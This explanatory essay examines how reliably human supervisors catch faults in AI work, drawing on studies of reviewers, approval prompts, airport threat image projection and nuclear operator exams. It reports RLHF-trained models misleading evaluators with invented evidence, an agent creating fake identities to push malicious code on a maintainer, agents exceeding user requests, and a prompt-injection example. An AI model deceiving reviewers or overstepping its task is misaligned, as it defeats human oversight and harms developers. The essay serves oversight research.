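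*Confirmation Bias* (Recchia, Mangat and colleagues, 2026) tested whether independent research is a better way to check an AI's answer than reading the AI's own explanation. In the study, 106 British freelancers answered 48 difficult questions over several weeks. The questions covered surgery, two areas of law and translation from Lojban, an invented language. For each question, participants first gave the probability that each of two answers was correct. They then read an answer from GPT-4, which they knew to be right most of the time, and spent about 20 minutes researching the question online. Half of them also received suggestions from GPT-4 on how to check its answer.

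GPT-4 was right 75% of the time. Participants' final answers were right 73% of the time with GPT-4's suggestions and 74% without them, so they would have done about as well by accepting every suggestion. When GPT-4 was wrong, participants' own research made them more confident in its answer on average. Several said they found nothing that contradicted the AI and took this as support for its answer.

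Finding no contradiction is some evidence that an answer is right. Suppose an AI is right 75% of the time, and a search exposes half of its wrong answers without ever casting doubt on a right one. Someone who searches and finds nothing should be 86% confident that the answer is right. Their confidence in the exposed answers should fall to zero, so their average confidence in wrong answers should drop from 75% to 43%. In the experiment, average confidence in wrong answers rose, which suggests that participants gave too much weight to finding nothing.

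Recchia and colleagues attribute the rise to confirmation bias, the tendency to favour evidence for what one already believes. That is plausible, but every participant saw GPT-4's answer before starting their research. A group that did the same research without seeing it would show whether the AI's answer caused the rise. The study also included only 12 questions that GPT-4 got wrong, and these may be questions on which a quick search misleads anyone. Experts judged that only 39% of the suggestions for these 12 questions were likely to lead a non-expert towards the right answer.

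The researchers also reanalysed an earlier experiment in which people working with a language model had outperformed both the model and people working alone. They suspect that people often answered the questions they knew and deferred to the model on the rest. This improves accuracy, but it provides no oversight once the model knows more than the person about every question. A persuasion test should therefore compare supervisors with people who get no advice and with someone who always accepts the AI's answer. If the supervisors are no more accurate than someone who always accepts the answer, their checking has not improved accuracy.

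### Training that rewards convincing answers

An AI could become misleading without anyone intending it. Developers often train language models by reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), in which the model learns to produce answers that get high ratings from people or from an automated judge trained on human ratings. If raters can't tell a correct answer from one that is wrong but convincing, the training may reward both.

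*Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) reported that RLHF barely improved the models' accuracy but made their wrong answers more convincing. The evaluators were 35 freelancers, who had three minutes to judge an answer about a long text, and 10 students with programming experience, who had ten minutes to judge a program. In one version of the reading task, evaluators accepted 41.0% of wrong answers before RLHF and 65.1% after it. For programs, the figure rose from 29.6% to 47.9%. Evaluators spent at least as long on the output of the RLHF-trained models, so the increase wasn't due to less effort.

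The trained model defended wrong answers with invented or selective evidence and more consistent arguments. Its faulty programs were harder to read and often passed evaluators' simple tests, whereas faulty programs from before the training usually failed the first test. If a test of reviewers uses planted faults, crude errors from an old model could make the reviewers look much better than they would against the model they supervise.

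In *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF'*, Chandna, Fluri and Carroll later cast doubt on the claim that ordinary training had caused the problem. They examined the code and found that it cut the training texts so short that the model usually couldn't have worked out the right answer. The automated judge that scored the answers never saw the texts. The model could therefore still learn to give convincing answers, but it had little opportunity to learn to give correct ones. When Chandna and colleagues supplied the full texts and used a newer model, training raised accuracy from 49% to 72%.

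They repeated only one of the three training set-ups and did not rerun the human study. When they shortened the texts again but kept the newer model, accuracy stayed near chance and the original pattern did not return, so the shortening may not explain everything. In a reply included in *Do language models really learn to mislead humans via RLHF*, Wen and colleagues argued that shortening texts is common in training and that hiding text from the judge simulated people who have no time to read long documents.

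The human results still show that evaluators can get worse at catching errors when a model changes, even if they try just as hard. These results are much weaker evidence that normal RLHF produces such a model. But the reply does identify a real danger. Supervisors who approve work without seeing the evidence for it may reward whatever sounds best.

### An attempt on a real reviewer

In July 2026, an AI agent tried to persuade a real reviewer to accept malicious code. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that evaluates AI models, was testing the agent's hacking skills. The agent had open internet access, and some safety filters were switched off. According to AISI's *Incident Report*, the agent created fake identities and used them to press the maintainer of a public software project to approve the code. Nobody had instructed it to deceive anyone. The maintainer recognised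 the code as malicious and refused.

The agent was running Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5. *Claude Mythos 5 made fake accounts to push malware on real developers* (Constantin, 2026) quotes a complaint the agent sent to a maintainer: "I don't think your warning is fair". *Mythos 5 Ignored Real-World Harm in July Attack* (Arghire, 2026) reports that Anthropic later called the model's behaviour severe.

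This does not prove that human review works, because one refusal in one attempt is compatible, at 95% confidence, with a hit rate as low as 5%. Incident reports are also a biased sample, because a maintainer who falls for such an approach may never find out. AISI had no monitoring designed to watch the test as it ran, and discovered the problem only when its security team noticed unusual network traffic. It concluded that in several cases the margin between failure and success had been narrow and had depended on "human vigilance".

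*AI Persuasion as a Threat to Human Control* (Levy, Yang and Pelrine, 2026), a paper from the research organisation FAR.AI, proposes measuring how easily AI systems can persuade the people who oversee them.

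## Reviewers of papers, code and agent actions

One maintainer's refusal is too little evidence to estimate a hit rate, so experimenters give many reviewers work with known faults and count how many faults they report. Medical journals were already doing this in the 1990s.

### Errors planted in medical papers

In *What errors do peer reviewers detect*, Schroter, Black and colleagues (2008) tested 607 peer reviewers for the *BMJ*, a general medical journal. They inserted nine major and five minor methodological errors into each of three papers, then sent all three to every reviewer over several months. Reviewers found an average of 2.58 of the major errors in the first paper, 2.71 in the second and 3.0 in the third, or roughly 30%. Some reviewers dropped out, and *Keep calm and carry on* reports that between 418 and 522 people reviewed each paper.

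In two experiments from 1998, reviewers missed most of the flaws planted in a paper. In one, Baxt and colleagues sent an invented drug trial with ten major errors to reviewers for an American journal of emergency medicine. Those who recommended rejecting it found 39% of the errors, and those who recommended publishing it found 17%. About two-thirds of all the reviewers didn't notice that the results didn't support the conclusions. In the other, 221 reviewers for the *BMJ* commented on an average of two of the eight planted weaknesses. Some of them didn't know they were in a study, and their results didn't differ significantly from those of the others.

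These counts probably understate what reviewers noticed. One reviewer who received a *BMJ* test paper with eight errors later wrote to Times Higher Education about it. The reviewer had told the editors that the paper was unpublishable, listed three fatal flaws and offered to look more closely if they wanted more. This review would score only three out of eight, even though one fatal flaw is enough for an editor to reject a paper.

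How well reviewers appear to perform depends heavily on the measure. *Effects of training on quality of peer review* (Schroter, Black and colleagues, 2004) is an earlier analysis of the same trial. On one test paper, reviewers without training found an average of only 2.13 of the nine major errors (24%), but 76% of them correctly recommended rejection. Every paper in the trial was faulty, so the trial can't show how many sound papers the same reviewers would have rejected.

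The lack of sound papers also makes it hard to interpret the effect of training. Some reviewers attended a workshop and others received a package to study on their own. On the next paper, the two trained groups found an average of 3.14 and 2.96 major errors, compared with 2.13 for the untrained group. But they were also more likely to recommend rejection (92% and 84% against 76%), so the training may have lowered their criterion, improved their ability to spot errors, or both. Six months later there was no longer any evidence of a benefit. *Impact of interventions to improve the quality of peer review* combined four trials of training, mentoring and feedback, with a total of 616 reviewers, and found no effect on review quality, though results varied a lot between trials.

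Reviewers in the *BMJ* trial spent nearly two hours on a paper, whether or not they had been trained, so it's unlikely that they were just skimming.

### Bugs planted in code

Professional programmers have done somewhat better in similar experiments. In *Deep Learning-based Code Reviews*, Tufano, Martin-Lopez and colleagues (2024) planted 48 problems, ranging from duplicated code to logic errors, in 12 small programs. Their 29 participants averaged 11 years of programming experience and completed 72 reviews. When they worked without help, they reported half of the planted problems in the median review.

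In another version of the task, reviewers started with a review written by ChatGPT, which they could edit or add to. The median share of problems found was still half. ChatGPT had already found 42% on average, so the reviewers added little. They mostly looked at the code it had flagged, and commented on 371 different lines between them, compared with 484 for unaided reviewers. They also took about as long as unaided reviewers. Tufano and colleagues suggest showing reviewers the automated review only after they have submitted their own.

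In a third version, the researchers gave reviewers a list of all the planted problems and presented it as an AI's work. The reviewers kept nearly every item. But they also kept most of the issues that ChatGPT really had raised, many of them trivial, so the result is weaker evidence of good judgment than it seems. A supervisor who is good at checking a list may also do very little searching for problems it left out.

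*LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs*, an earlier OpenAI study by McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues (2024), found a wider gap between people and machines. Paid contractors reviewed code written by ChatGPT into which other contractors had inserted bugs. The reviewers had a median of five years' experience with Python, spent about 50 minutes on each item and could run the code, but they caught far fewer bugs than language models did. The researchers gave three main reasons, starting with the most important: the contractors made fewer comments, they sometimes didn't know the software library, and some of the bugs were hard. The bugs were not typical, since the people who inserted them had been asked to find ones that an AI reviewer would sometimes miss.

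Reviewers sometimes miss flaws they are able to find. In the experiment reported in *Why Don't Developers Detect Improper Input Validation?*, developers first reviewed code containing a common security weakness as they usually would. The researchers then told those who had missed it that the code contained a weakness and asked them to look again. According to *Software Security during Modern Code Review* (2022), several developers missed the weakness although it was well known and easy to detect, but many of those who were warned could then find it.

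A general instruction can help too. *Less is More* (Braz, Aeberhard and colleagues, 2022) reports an online experiment with 150 participants, in which asking them to focus on security made them eight times as likely to detect the planted weaknesses. Adding a security checklist made no significant further difference, even when the researchers had tailored it to the code. Employers can't simply copy this, because a reviewer told to concentrate on security may pay less attention to everything else, and telling them to concentrate on everything would be no better than giving no instruction.

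Reviewers also have more to read now than when most of these experiments took place. *Level Up! AI-Driven Challenges and Adaptations to Code Review Practices* (2026) draws on 24 interviews and 2,590 survey responses from a large software company. Developers there said AI-assisted changes increased the burden on reviewers, partly because the changes were larger and more numerous, and their authors took less responsibility for them. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) looked at public AI software projects from 224 organisations. By June 2026, human reviewers were making 36% as many comments per thousand lines on AI-assisted changes as they had made on all changes in early 2024. For other changes the figure was 46%.

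Those figures suggest that reviewers are paying less attention, but the number of comments they leave is a poor measure of the share of flaws they catch. They might comment less because the code has improved, or because an automated reviewer has already made the obvious points.

### Anthropic's experiment with approval prompts

Approving an agent's action should be easier than reviewing a program, because the reviewer judges only one action. In August 2026, Anthropic published the largest experiment on how well people judge such actions.

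The company hired 1,053 professional testers through a research vendor for a coding study. The testers used Claude Code in an environment set up for the study and approved or refused its requests. They knew they were being evaluated but not what the study measured. Partway through each session, the experimenters replaced the text of one approval prompt with a clearly dangerous command. Only the displayed text changed, so the dangerous command would not run even if the tester approved it.

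The testers refused the command 143 times, or 13.6% of the time (95% confidence interval about 11.6% to 15.8%). Anthropic gave the same commands to an automated check, a separate AI model that decides whether the agent may go ahead. The check blocked 937 of them, or 89%. In 800 cases it blocked a command that the tester had approved, and in six it allowed one that the tester had refused.

About 17% of testers who saw the dangerous command early in a session refused it, compared with about 5% of those who saw it after 50 or more other prompts. This could be the vigilance decrement, or the testers may have learned that the prompts were harmless. The two groups may also have contained different kinds of people, because each tester saw only one dangerous command and Anthropic doesn't explain how it chose when to show it. If it didn't choose at random, the later group may have included more people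 who click quickly, since they get through more prompts.

### What the 13.6% measures

The sample is large enough that chance can't explain the poor result, but it's unclear how the testers behaved. Perhaps 13.6% of them read every prompt and the rest read none, or perhaps everyone read about one prompt in seven. In the first case, an employer should choose supervisors more carefully, and in the second it should change how often the agent asks. Giving each tester two dangerous commands would have distinguished these possibilities, because about 13.6% of testers would catch both in the first case and fewer than 2% would in the second.

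Anthropic also doesn't report how often the testers refused harmless commands. The rough d′ of 0.8 is based on the 3% rejection rate of ordinary users. If the testers refused 13.6% of harmless commands, d′ would be zero, and if they refused only 1%, it would be about 1.2. Every session included harmless prompts, so the experiment should have produced the data needed to calculate the testers' actual rate.

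Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* reports that an earlier version of the automated check wrongly blocked 0.4% of 10,000 actions from employees' real work. The check's 89% is therefore unlikely to come from blocking nearly everything. The article also reports that the check missed 17% of 52 real cases in which an agent had gone beyond what the user wanted. With so few cases, the true rate could be from about 9% to 30%.

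The testers weren't working on their own projects, which may have made them less careful. A command that wipes a computer is dangerous on a developer's laptop but harmless in a temporary environment, and a tester who understood this might reasonably have approved it. On the other hand, people usually take more care when they know they are being evaluated. Developers at their own desks may also be more absorbed in the task and have seen thousands of prompts rather than dozens.

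Some testers may have read the command without recognising the danger. Most probably could have recognised it, since Anthropic calls the commands clearly dangerous and describes the testers as developers in a chart caption. But the experiment had no group that judged the same commands with no other task. If that group had refused 95% of them, inattention would explain nearly all of the misses. If it had refused 40%, many of the misses would have come from lack of knowledge, and making people pay attention would help much less.

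Finally, Anthropic was justifying a product change. A week after publishing the results, it made the automated check the default for most individual and team subscribers, and it says the change lets agents work for longer without interruption. It also chose the commands used in the test, and may have favoured the kinds of danger its check was built to catch. I expect an independent test would find a smaller gap, but its findings would have to be very different to reverse the result. Even if people caught three times as many dangerous commands as the testers did, they would still catch fewer than half as many as the check.

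The experiment doesn't show that the check is better than a careful person. In the earlier article, Anthropic said that switching to the check is "arguably a regression" for someone who reviews every action carefully. The company still recommends that users review high-stakes changes themselves.

### Usage data and flagged sessions

Anthropic supports the experiment with its usage records, in which users approve 97% of prompts but reject 39% of plans. The difference shows that users are willing to disagree with the agent, but it doesn't show that they are careless with prompts, because people reject plans for many reasons unrelated to danger, such as wanting a different design.

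Many users have also chosen to see fewer prompts. In June 2026, about half of active command-line users had written a rule that lets some shell commands run without approval, and most of these rules were broad enough to allow almost anything. A quarter of interactive sessions began with the prompts switched off. A hit rate for prompts doesn't cover these actions, since no one was asked to approve them.

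Anthropic also compared manual approval with the automated check in real sessions from May and June 2026. It used only sessions that its safety system had flagged for review, from accounts that had agreed to share their data. An AI model graded how much harm the agent had done and how explicitly the user had asked for it. Serious harm that the user hadn't explicitly requested appeared in 6.3% of flagged sessions with manual approval and 2.4% of those with the automated check.

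This comparison is weaker than the experiment because it leaves out the sessions that the system didn't flag. Suppose serious harm occurs in 24 of every 100,000 sessions, whether a person or the check approves the actions, and the system flags all 24. If it flags 380 manual sessions per 100,000 and 1,000 automated ones, 6.3% of the flagged manual sessions and 2.4% of the flagged automated ones will be harmful, even though both modes are equally safe. Users also chose their own mode, and they may have chosen differently for risky projects. To compare the modes fairly, Anthropic would need the rate of harm among all sessions, preferably with users assigned to a mode at random.

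### When unsafe requests are common

Two smaller experiments from 2026 do report how often people refused acceptable actions. In *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow*, Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues (2026) asked 80 volunteers to each approve or deny 12 requests from an agent, half of them unsafe. With an ordinary prompt, which gave only a short description of the action, the volunteers denied 45% of the unsafe requests and 8% of the safe ones, a d′ of about 1.3.

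Inattention explains only some of these misses, because many of the requests looked harmless on their own. Sending a file to an approved recipient might break the user's instructions because of what the agent had put in the file several steps earlier. Other volunteers who could see the instructions and a full log of the agent's steps stopped 67.5% of unsafe requests. The rate was 75.8% when volunteers saw a statement of the steps' combined effect, based on the same facts, but this further gain could be due to chance.

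Refusals of safe requests also rose, from 8% with the ordinary prompt to 14% with the last version. In signal detection terms, people became better at recognising unsafe requests (d′ rose to about 1.8) and more willing to refuse (c fell from about 0.75 to 0.2).

In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026), people without a software background supervised a simulated assistant through a day of email, travel and shopping. Seven of the assistant's 18 actions went beyond what the user had requested. The 34 participants who had to approve or block each action blocked 59.6% of those overreaching actions and allowed 94.1% of the actions the task required.

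The average covers large differences between actions. Thirty of the 34 participants let the assistant phone the airport to confirm a flight, which nobody had asked it to do, but only seven let it announce publicly that the user was travelling. Some participants may have thought the phone call was helpful, but Yan counts it as a fault because it went beyond the task. Counting only actions that users objected to would give a higher hit rate from the same decisions.

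Another group first wrote general rules about spending, sending, deleting and reading private information. This cut the average number of prompts from 18 to 11, but the share of overreach the group blocked was about 20 percentage points lower. Most people had set their rules to "ask", and when the assistant asked, they were no more careful despite the fewer prompts and approved two-thirds of the actions that went too far. The comparison is imperfect because Yan recruited some of this group after the random assignment had ended.

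### Why the catch rates differ

The table compares reviewers who had no help from an AI reviewer. For Hossain and colleagues, it gives the result with the ordinary prompt.

| Experiment | Items with a fault | Time per item | Faults caught | Sound items refused |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Schroter and colleagues, medical papers | All | Nearly 2 hours | About 30% of major errors | Not measured |
| Tufano and colleagues, programs | All | Over 30 minutes | 50% (median) | Not measured |
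| Hossain and colleagues, agent requests | 6 of 12 | 16 seconds (median) | 45% | 8% |
| Yan, agent actions | 7 of 18 | 8 seconds | 60% | 6% |
| Anthropic, approval prompts | 1 per session | Not reported | 13.6% | Not reported |

People who spent eight seconds on an action caught a larger share of faults than people who spent two hours on a paper, but the tasks differed too much to show that faster review is better. The journal reviewers had to find nine errors in a long document, and many may have stopped once they had enough to reject it. Reviewers of papers and code also need specialised knowledge, while Yan's participants read plain descriptions of everyday actions.

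Anthropic's testers had the lowest hit rate, although each had to recognise only one command on the screen. One likely reason is that they had a coding task to finish and the prompts interrupted it, whereas checking was the whole job in the other four experiments. Parasuraman and colleagues found a similar difference in their flight simulation, where people caught nearly every failure if they had only the gauges to watch. In interviews for *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), software practitioners said that how closely they monitored an agent depended on the perceived risk, their trust in the agent, and practical matters such as time and fatigue.

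The other likely reason is that dangerous commands were rare. Participants in the studies by Yan and by Hossain and colleagues saw an unacceptable action every two or three decisions, so they had good reason to keep looking. Hossain and colleagues warn that habit may become the main danger when violations are rare, and recommend that future studies vary how often violations occur.

An experiment could separate the two explanations with four groups of developers. Two groups would do their own coding while approving an agent's commands, and two would only review commands from someone else's session. Within each pair, one group would see a dangerous command once in 50 prompts and the other once in five. If the hit rate rose mainly when people were only reviewing, a company could make reviewing commands a separate job. If it rose mainly when dangerous commands were common, a separate reviewer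 would soon start missing them too.

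## Planting test items in live work

If supervisors miss faults because faults are rare, an employer can add test faults to their work. Many airports do this with threat image projection, software that inserts pictures of weapons or bombs into the X-ray images that baggage screeners inspect during ordinary shifts. The testers in Anthropic's experiment with approval prompts, by contrast, worked in an environment built for the study.

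Real threats are so rare that a screener might not meet one in an entire career, as Muhl-Richardson, Parker and colleagues (2021) note in *Improved X-ray baggage screening sensitivity with 'targetless' search training*. Without planted threats, an airport would have little on-the-job evidence of which screeners are good at finding threats.

### From image to retraining

Riz à Porta, Sterchi and Schwaninger (2022) describe the process in *How Realistic Is Threat Image Projection for X-ray Baggage Screening?* For a passenger's suitcase, it works like this:

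1. The software picks an X-ray picture of a threat, such as a handgun, from its library.
2. It chooses a position and angle for the gun and merges the two images, adjusting the gun's colour and brightness to suit whatever overlaps it.
3. The screener inspects the combined image and either flags the suitcase or lets it through.
4. The screener gets feedback. Anyone who flagged the gun learns at once that it was a projection.
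5. The software stores the response, and each screener's stored responses give a hit rate.
6. A screener whose hit rate is too low has to retrain. At many airports under EU rules, they can't return to screening until they pass a test on interpreting X-ray images.

In the United States, managers must check the scores every month, according to *Aviation Security* (2016), a report by Congress's audit agency, the GAO. The pass mark is secret.

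The score counts hits but not false alarms, so a screener could raise it by flagging more bags. Airports could correct for this with fairly little extra work, because staff already have to search flagged bags and could record how often they find nothing.

### How realistic the planted threats look

At one European airport, screeners caught 88% of the projected threats. Earlier studies reported rates of about 80% and 90%. These figures would mean little if the images were obviously fake, so Riz à Porta and colleagues took 600 projected images from that airport's machines and asked 51 of its screeners to rate them. At least 12 screeners rated each image.

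Based on average ratings, 24% of the images had the threat in an implausible place or at an odd angle, such as appearing to pass through the heel of a shoe. In 26%, the scenario was unlikely, such as a gun lying on top of a small purse, where no terrorist would put it. At least one of these problems appeared in 34% of the images. They were much more common when the software had added the threat to loose items in a tray (65%) than when it had added it to a bag (8%). Placement errors are harder to notice in a full bag because an X-ray image often doesn't show which of two overlapping objects is on top.

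These flaws can't have inflated the hit rate by much. Even if the screeners caught all 34 unrealistic threats in every 100, they must also have caught 54 of the other 66, or 82%. But the raters could report only the flaws they recognised, and few of them had probably seen an X-ray of a real bomb. An image that looked realistic to them may still have been easier to spot than a carefully hidden bomb.

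Screeners who do well on projected threats also tend to do well on their certification test, so the hit rate is a reasonable guide to which screeners need training. It is a poor predictor of how many real bombs would get through.

### Tests with physical weapons

In 2015, auditors posing as passengers tried to carry unusable handguns and imitation explosives through US airport checkpoints. They worked for the inspector general, or internal watchdog, of the Department of Homeland Security. They succeeded in 67 of 70 tests, according to *Undercover DHS Tests Find Security Failures at US Airports*, an ABC News report by Fishel, Thomas and colleagues (2015). Government officials confirmed the figure to CNN, according to the Las Vegas Review-Journal's *TSA screeners failed to detect banned explosives, weapons at multiple airports*. The official results are classified, but Roth (2015), the inspector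 general at the time, called them "disappointing and troubling" in *TSA*, a statement to Congress. He also said that the tests took place at eight airports, not the dozens that ABC had reported.

Three detections in 70 is a hit rate of about 4%, with a 95% confidence interval from about 1% to 12%. This is far below 88%, but the two figures come from different people doing different jobs. The 88% is from Europe, and US scores on projected threats are secret. More importantly, GAO reports that the auditors hid the objects on their bodies, so the person watching the X-ray screen, whom threat image projection tests, had no chance to see them. Finding them depended on body scanners, the software that interprets the scans, and officers who pat passengers down.

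Roth blamed failures in technology and procedures as well as human error, and said that some layers of security were missing. Faulty equipment could produce a very low score even if the staff were good. Suppose the equipment reveals only 5% of the test objects, and officers catch 88% of those. The checkpoint will then stop about 4% of all the test objects. This is only an illustration, because the share of the 2015 failures due to people is not public.

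A later audit found equipment that was clearly at fault. US passengers began keeping their shoes on at checkpoints in July 2025. A classified audit completed that November found that many body scanners couldn't effectively detect threats in shoes, according to IBTimes UK's *Watchdog Claims Kristi Noem Ended Shoes-Off Rule Despite TSA Warning*. Threat image projection can't expose this problem, because it puts the threat directly on the screen and doesn't test whether the scanner can detect it.

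The best evidence that one workforce can get different scores on the same type of test comes from the Transportation Security Administration (TSA), which covertly tests its own screeners. In about 6,500 tests a year, local role players try to take prohibited items through checkpoints. In 2015, TSA hired a contractor to repeat these tests at 40 airports, and screeners did worse than they had in the local tests.

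TSA suspected that the local tests had not stayed secret. Officials at seven of the ten airports GAO contacted said it was hard to find anonymous role players. One small airport used new recruits, FBI staff and National Guard members because its screeners would have recognised most local TSA employees. The gap between the two sets of results later narrowed, which TSA attributed to better communication with the people running the local tests.

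Weaknesses found by testing may still go unfixed. After the 2015 audit, TSA gave almost all its screeners an eight-hour course, but DHS OIG (2017), the inspector general's next round of tests, again found weaknesses in screeners, equipment and procedures. GAO found that TSA didn't track whether airports acted on the recommendations from TSA's own covert tests. In March 2026, CBS News' *A security warning, buried* reported that TSA had gone five months without responding to the audit that covered shoes. A commentary from the Council on Foreign Relations, a think tank, argues that ignoring the results of such a test can be far worse than never running it.

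### Whether planting improves detection

Planted threats might also help screeners find real ones, by offsetting the low-prevalence effect. Becker and colleagues tested this on students. In their first experiment, students looked for a T among Ls in 250 displays, 25 of which contained a T. In one version, the researchers added 50 more displays that all contained a T, and circled it after the student had answered. Only the original 250 counted towards the score. Students found more of the Ts with the extra displays included, and false alarms stayed at about 1%. In a third version, the researchers added the extra displays in one batch halfway through, half of them with a T, and this worked about as well.

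The benefit was mostly limited to the kind of target the researchers had planted. In the second experiment, 160 students looked for either a T or an O. When all the planted targets were the same letter, students got much better at finding that letter and no better at finding the other one. When a letter made up 20% of the planted targets, students got slightly better at finding it.

Planted items may not have to match the real targets exactly. In an earlier study by Wolfe and colleagues, people searched for guns and knives, and planting some helped even though they were not the same guns and knives as in the real trials. Becker and colleagues think planting a mixture of weapons might make people better at finding weapons in general, but they haven't tested this.

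Planting worked even without feedback. In the fourth experiment, about half of the 81 students got no feedback and couldn't tell the planted displays from the others. Across all the students, the hit rate rose from 68.7% without planted displays to 74.4% with them, and the rise was not reliably larger for those who got feedback. This is probably because planting makes targets seem more common, so people look harder for their features.

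Becker and colleagues still recommend feedback, partly because the students who received it had a higher hit rate overall (75.1% against 68.0%). This evidence is weak because those averages include the part of the experiment in which nobody received feedback. Some of the difference may come from better searchers being assigned to that group by chance.

A gain of about six percentage points is useful, but the researchers planted one display for every three real ones to get it, and few employers would accept a third more work for their reviewers. Results from airports are more encouraging. Research cited by Becker and colleagues found that detection rose at airports that had adopted threat image projection compared with those that had not, though the two groups of airports may have differed in other ways too.

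### A procedure for supervisors of AI

An employer could adapt the airport method to people who review an AI agent's work. The table shows which parts researchers have tried with people supervising AI.

| Step | Evidence so far |
|---|---|
| Choosing faults | Experiments have used planted bugs and dangerous commands |
| Making them realistic | Extrapolated from baggage screening |
| Deciding how often to plant them | Anthropic planted one per session; the effect of planting more is extrapolated from letter searches |
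| Blocking any real effect | Anthropic did this in a test environment |
| Telling the supervisor afterwards | Extrapolated from baggage screening and letter searches |
| Rotating the faults | Extrapolated from baggage screening |

The tester should start with the harms the supervisor is there to prevent, and plant faults of each kind. The software developer Simon Willison (2026) distinguishes accidents, such as an agent deleting the wrong files, from prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in material the agent reads. Willison imagines a software package whose instructions tell the agent to fetch some files before running its tests, using a program that also steals the user's data. The command would look like routine preparation, so a supervisor who reliably rejects commands to wipe a disk might still approve it.

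It's also worth planting one kind of fault only occasionally. If supervisors get better at catching the usual faults but not that one, they have learned to pass the test rather than to review the agent's work more carefully.

No set of planted faults can cover everything, and Muhl-Richardson and colleagues suggest another way to prepare people for the unexpected. They trained one group of novices to recognise safe objects in X-ray images and another to recognise threats. On bags with at most one of the safe objects the first group had studied, that group had a d′ of 1.34 and the group trained on threats had 0.81. Half of all the test bags contained a threat, far more than in an airport, so the advantage may not hold in real screening. But it might help to teach reviewers to recognise an agent's normal work as well as its mistakes.

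A planted fault should fit the task. An order to delete the customer database is conspicuous in the middle of a spelling correction. The best source is probably the current model's past mistakes, because errors from an older model may be cruder. The tester can check realism by mixing planted faults with genuine ones and asking experienced reviewers to pick out the fakes. Airport security can hardly do this because it has so few genuine threats. The faults should also appear in every part of the work. Riz à Porta and colleagues advise airports to project more threats into bags, where they look realistic, but to keep some in trays so that screeners don't stop paying attention to trays. Similarly, reviewers who see planted faults only in commands may stop reading the agent's edits to files.

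Realism matters most when an employer uses the score to estimate how many real faults got through. Suppose reviewers catch 80% of planted faults and also find 12 real ones. If real faults are equally hard to spot, there were 15 and the reviewers missed three. If they catch only 60% of real faults, there were 20 and they missed eight.

Some tests should begin with an action by the agent, because altering the text of a prompt tests only the person who reads it. The tester can have the agent attempt a harmless imitation of a dangerous action, such as sending fake customer records to an outside address that the company controls. This tests whether the log records the action, whether the display shows it, and whether the supervisor stops it. Outsiders should run at least some of these tests, given what happened when TSA's local staff ran their own.

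If a reviewer checks 40 items a day, planting one fault a day adds little work and produces about 20 results a month. That is too few for a monthly pass mark. If the mark is 70%, a reviewer whose true hit rate is 80% will fall below it through bad luck in about 9% of months, and has about a two-in-three chance of doing so at least once a year. Judging people on three months of results at a time reduces the yearly chance to about 9%. An employer who plants faults for only one month a year can't assume the score holds for the other eleven months, because faults will be rarer then.

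The tester must also make sure a missed fault does no harm. Changing only the displayed text, as Anthropic did, does this, but in live work the altered text would hide a genuine request that nobody has read. After the test, the system should therefore show the supervisor the genuine request and ask again. It should also keep any refusal of the altered request from reaching the agent, which might otherwise abandon a sound plan.

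Planting test items is harder in code review because the bug has to be in the code itself. The company needs to record each planted bug in a register that reviewers can't see, and its release system should block any change on the register until someone has removed the bug. In live monitoring, a simulated fault might distract the operator from a real one, so the tester must be able to cancel the simulation immediately.

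Supervisors should learn the result of each test immediately, so that those who catch a planted fault don't waste time investigating it and those who miss one can see what it looked like. The message should make clear that the tester planted the fault, or the supervisor may lose trust in an agent that did nothing wrong. If planted faults are more common than real ones, supervisors may also start to assume that any fault they find is a test. They should treat every fault as real until they learn otherwise.

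Finally, the tester should keep changing the faults. At the European airport, each threat picture in the study had appeared an average of about 376 times in a year. TSA uses its results to replace pictures that nearly everyone spots and to re-examine those that people often miss, in case they are unrealistically hard. This depends on complete records, but in 2013 nearly 14% of US airports submitted no results.

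Removing planted faults because supervisors miss them can hide a real weakness. A tester should drop such a fault only if experts with plenty of time can't find it either. Replacing easy faults with harder ones will lower the average score even if the supervisors are as good as before. To compare scores over time, the tester can keep a small part of the set of faults unchanged until the company replaces the model.

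## Certifying operators together with their equipment

Employers can plant faults to measure how well supervisors perform on the job. Nuclear regulators want evidence before operators start work, because the first missed fault could cause a disaster. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) examines operators in a simulator before it licenses them. It also asks any company that designs a new control room to show that real crews can run the plant from it.

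| | Operator licence examination | Integrated system validation |
|---|---|---|
| What it tests | One person | Equipment, software, procedures and crew together |
| Who takes part | People who want a licence | Crews typical of those who will work there |
| What follows a failure | The person gets no licence | The company must fix the problem before the NRC accepts the design |

### Examining operators in a simulator

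Licence applicants take a written examination and an operating test. Under the federal rule in FindLaw's *Operating tests*, the operating test consists of a walk through the plant and exercises in a simulator, or in the plant itself if the NRC agrees. Up to three people work in the simulator as a crew, but the NRC grades each separately.

An exercise follows a script and usually lasts 60 to 90 minutes. It starts with the plant in an ordinary state, perhaps with an instrument out of service and some maintenance under way. Then equipment begins to fail. A tube might develop a small leak, and the examiners might hold the plant in that condition for a while to see how the crew allows for it. The NRC prefers gradual failures to sudden ones, which often leave operators with little to do except watch. It also tells script writers that a leak shouldn't always lead to a burst tube, since applicants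 would learn to expect one.

Examiners pay most attention to critical tasks, which are actions that matter to the safety of the plant and the public. A critical task needs four things:

- A cue, such as an alarm or a step in a procedure, that shows when to act.
- Feedback that lets at least one member of the crew see whether the action worked, or that doing nothing is making matters worse.
- A way to succeed in that particular exercise.
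- A measurable standard, including the point by which the crew must have acted.

The standard "Start the pump if pressure falls below 1,400 pounds per square inch" would be inadequate, because an operator could wait until the pressure reached zero and still meet it.

Someone who plants faults to test the supervisors of an AI system could use the same list. A dangerous approval prompt meets most of the requirements, since the command is on the screen, the supervisor can refuse it, and the deadline is the moment of approval. Feedback is harder to provide because a hidden defect may cause no trouble for months.

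The list also excludes much of what supervisors do. The NRC does not accept "understanding", or observing that a system responded as expected, as a standard for a critical task, because examiners can't measure either objectively. The examination must still include cases where automation fails and the operator takes over. NRC's *NUREG-1021 Revision 12 Training on Changes* (2021) gives the example of starting a standby pump that should have started by itself. Checking that an automatic shutdown worked doesn't count as such a case, although that sort of checking is most of the job for a person who reviews an AI system's output.

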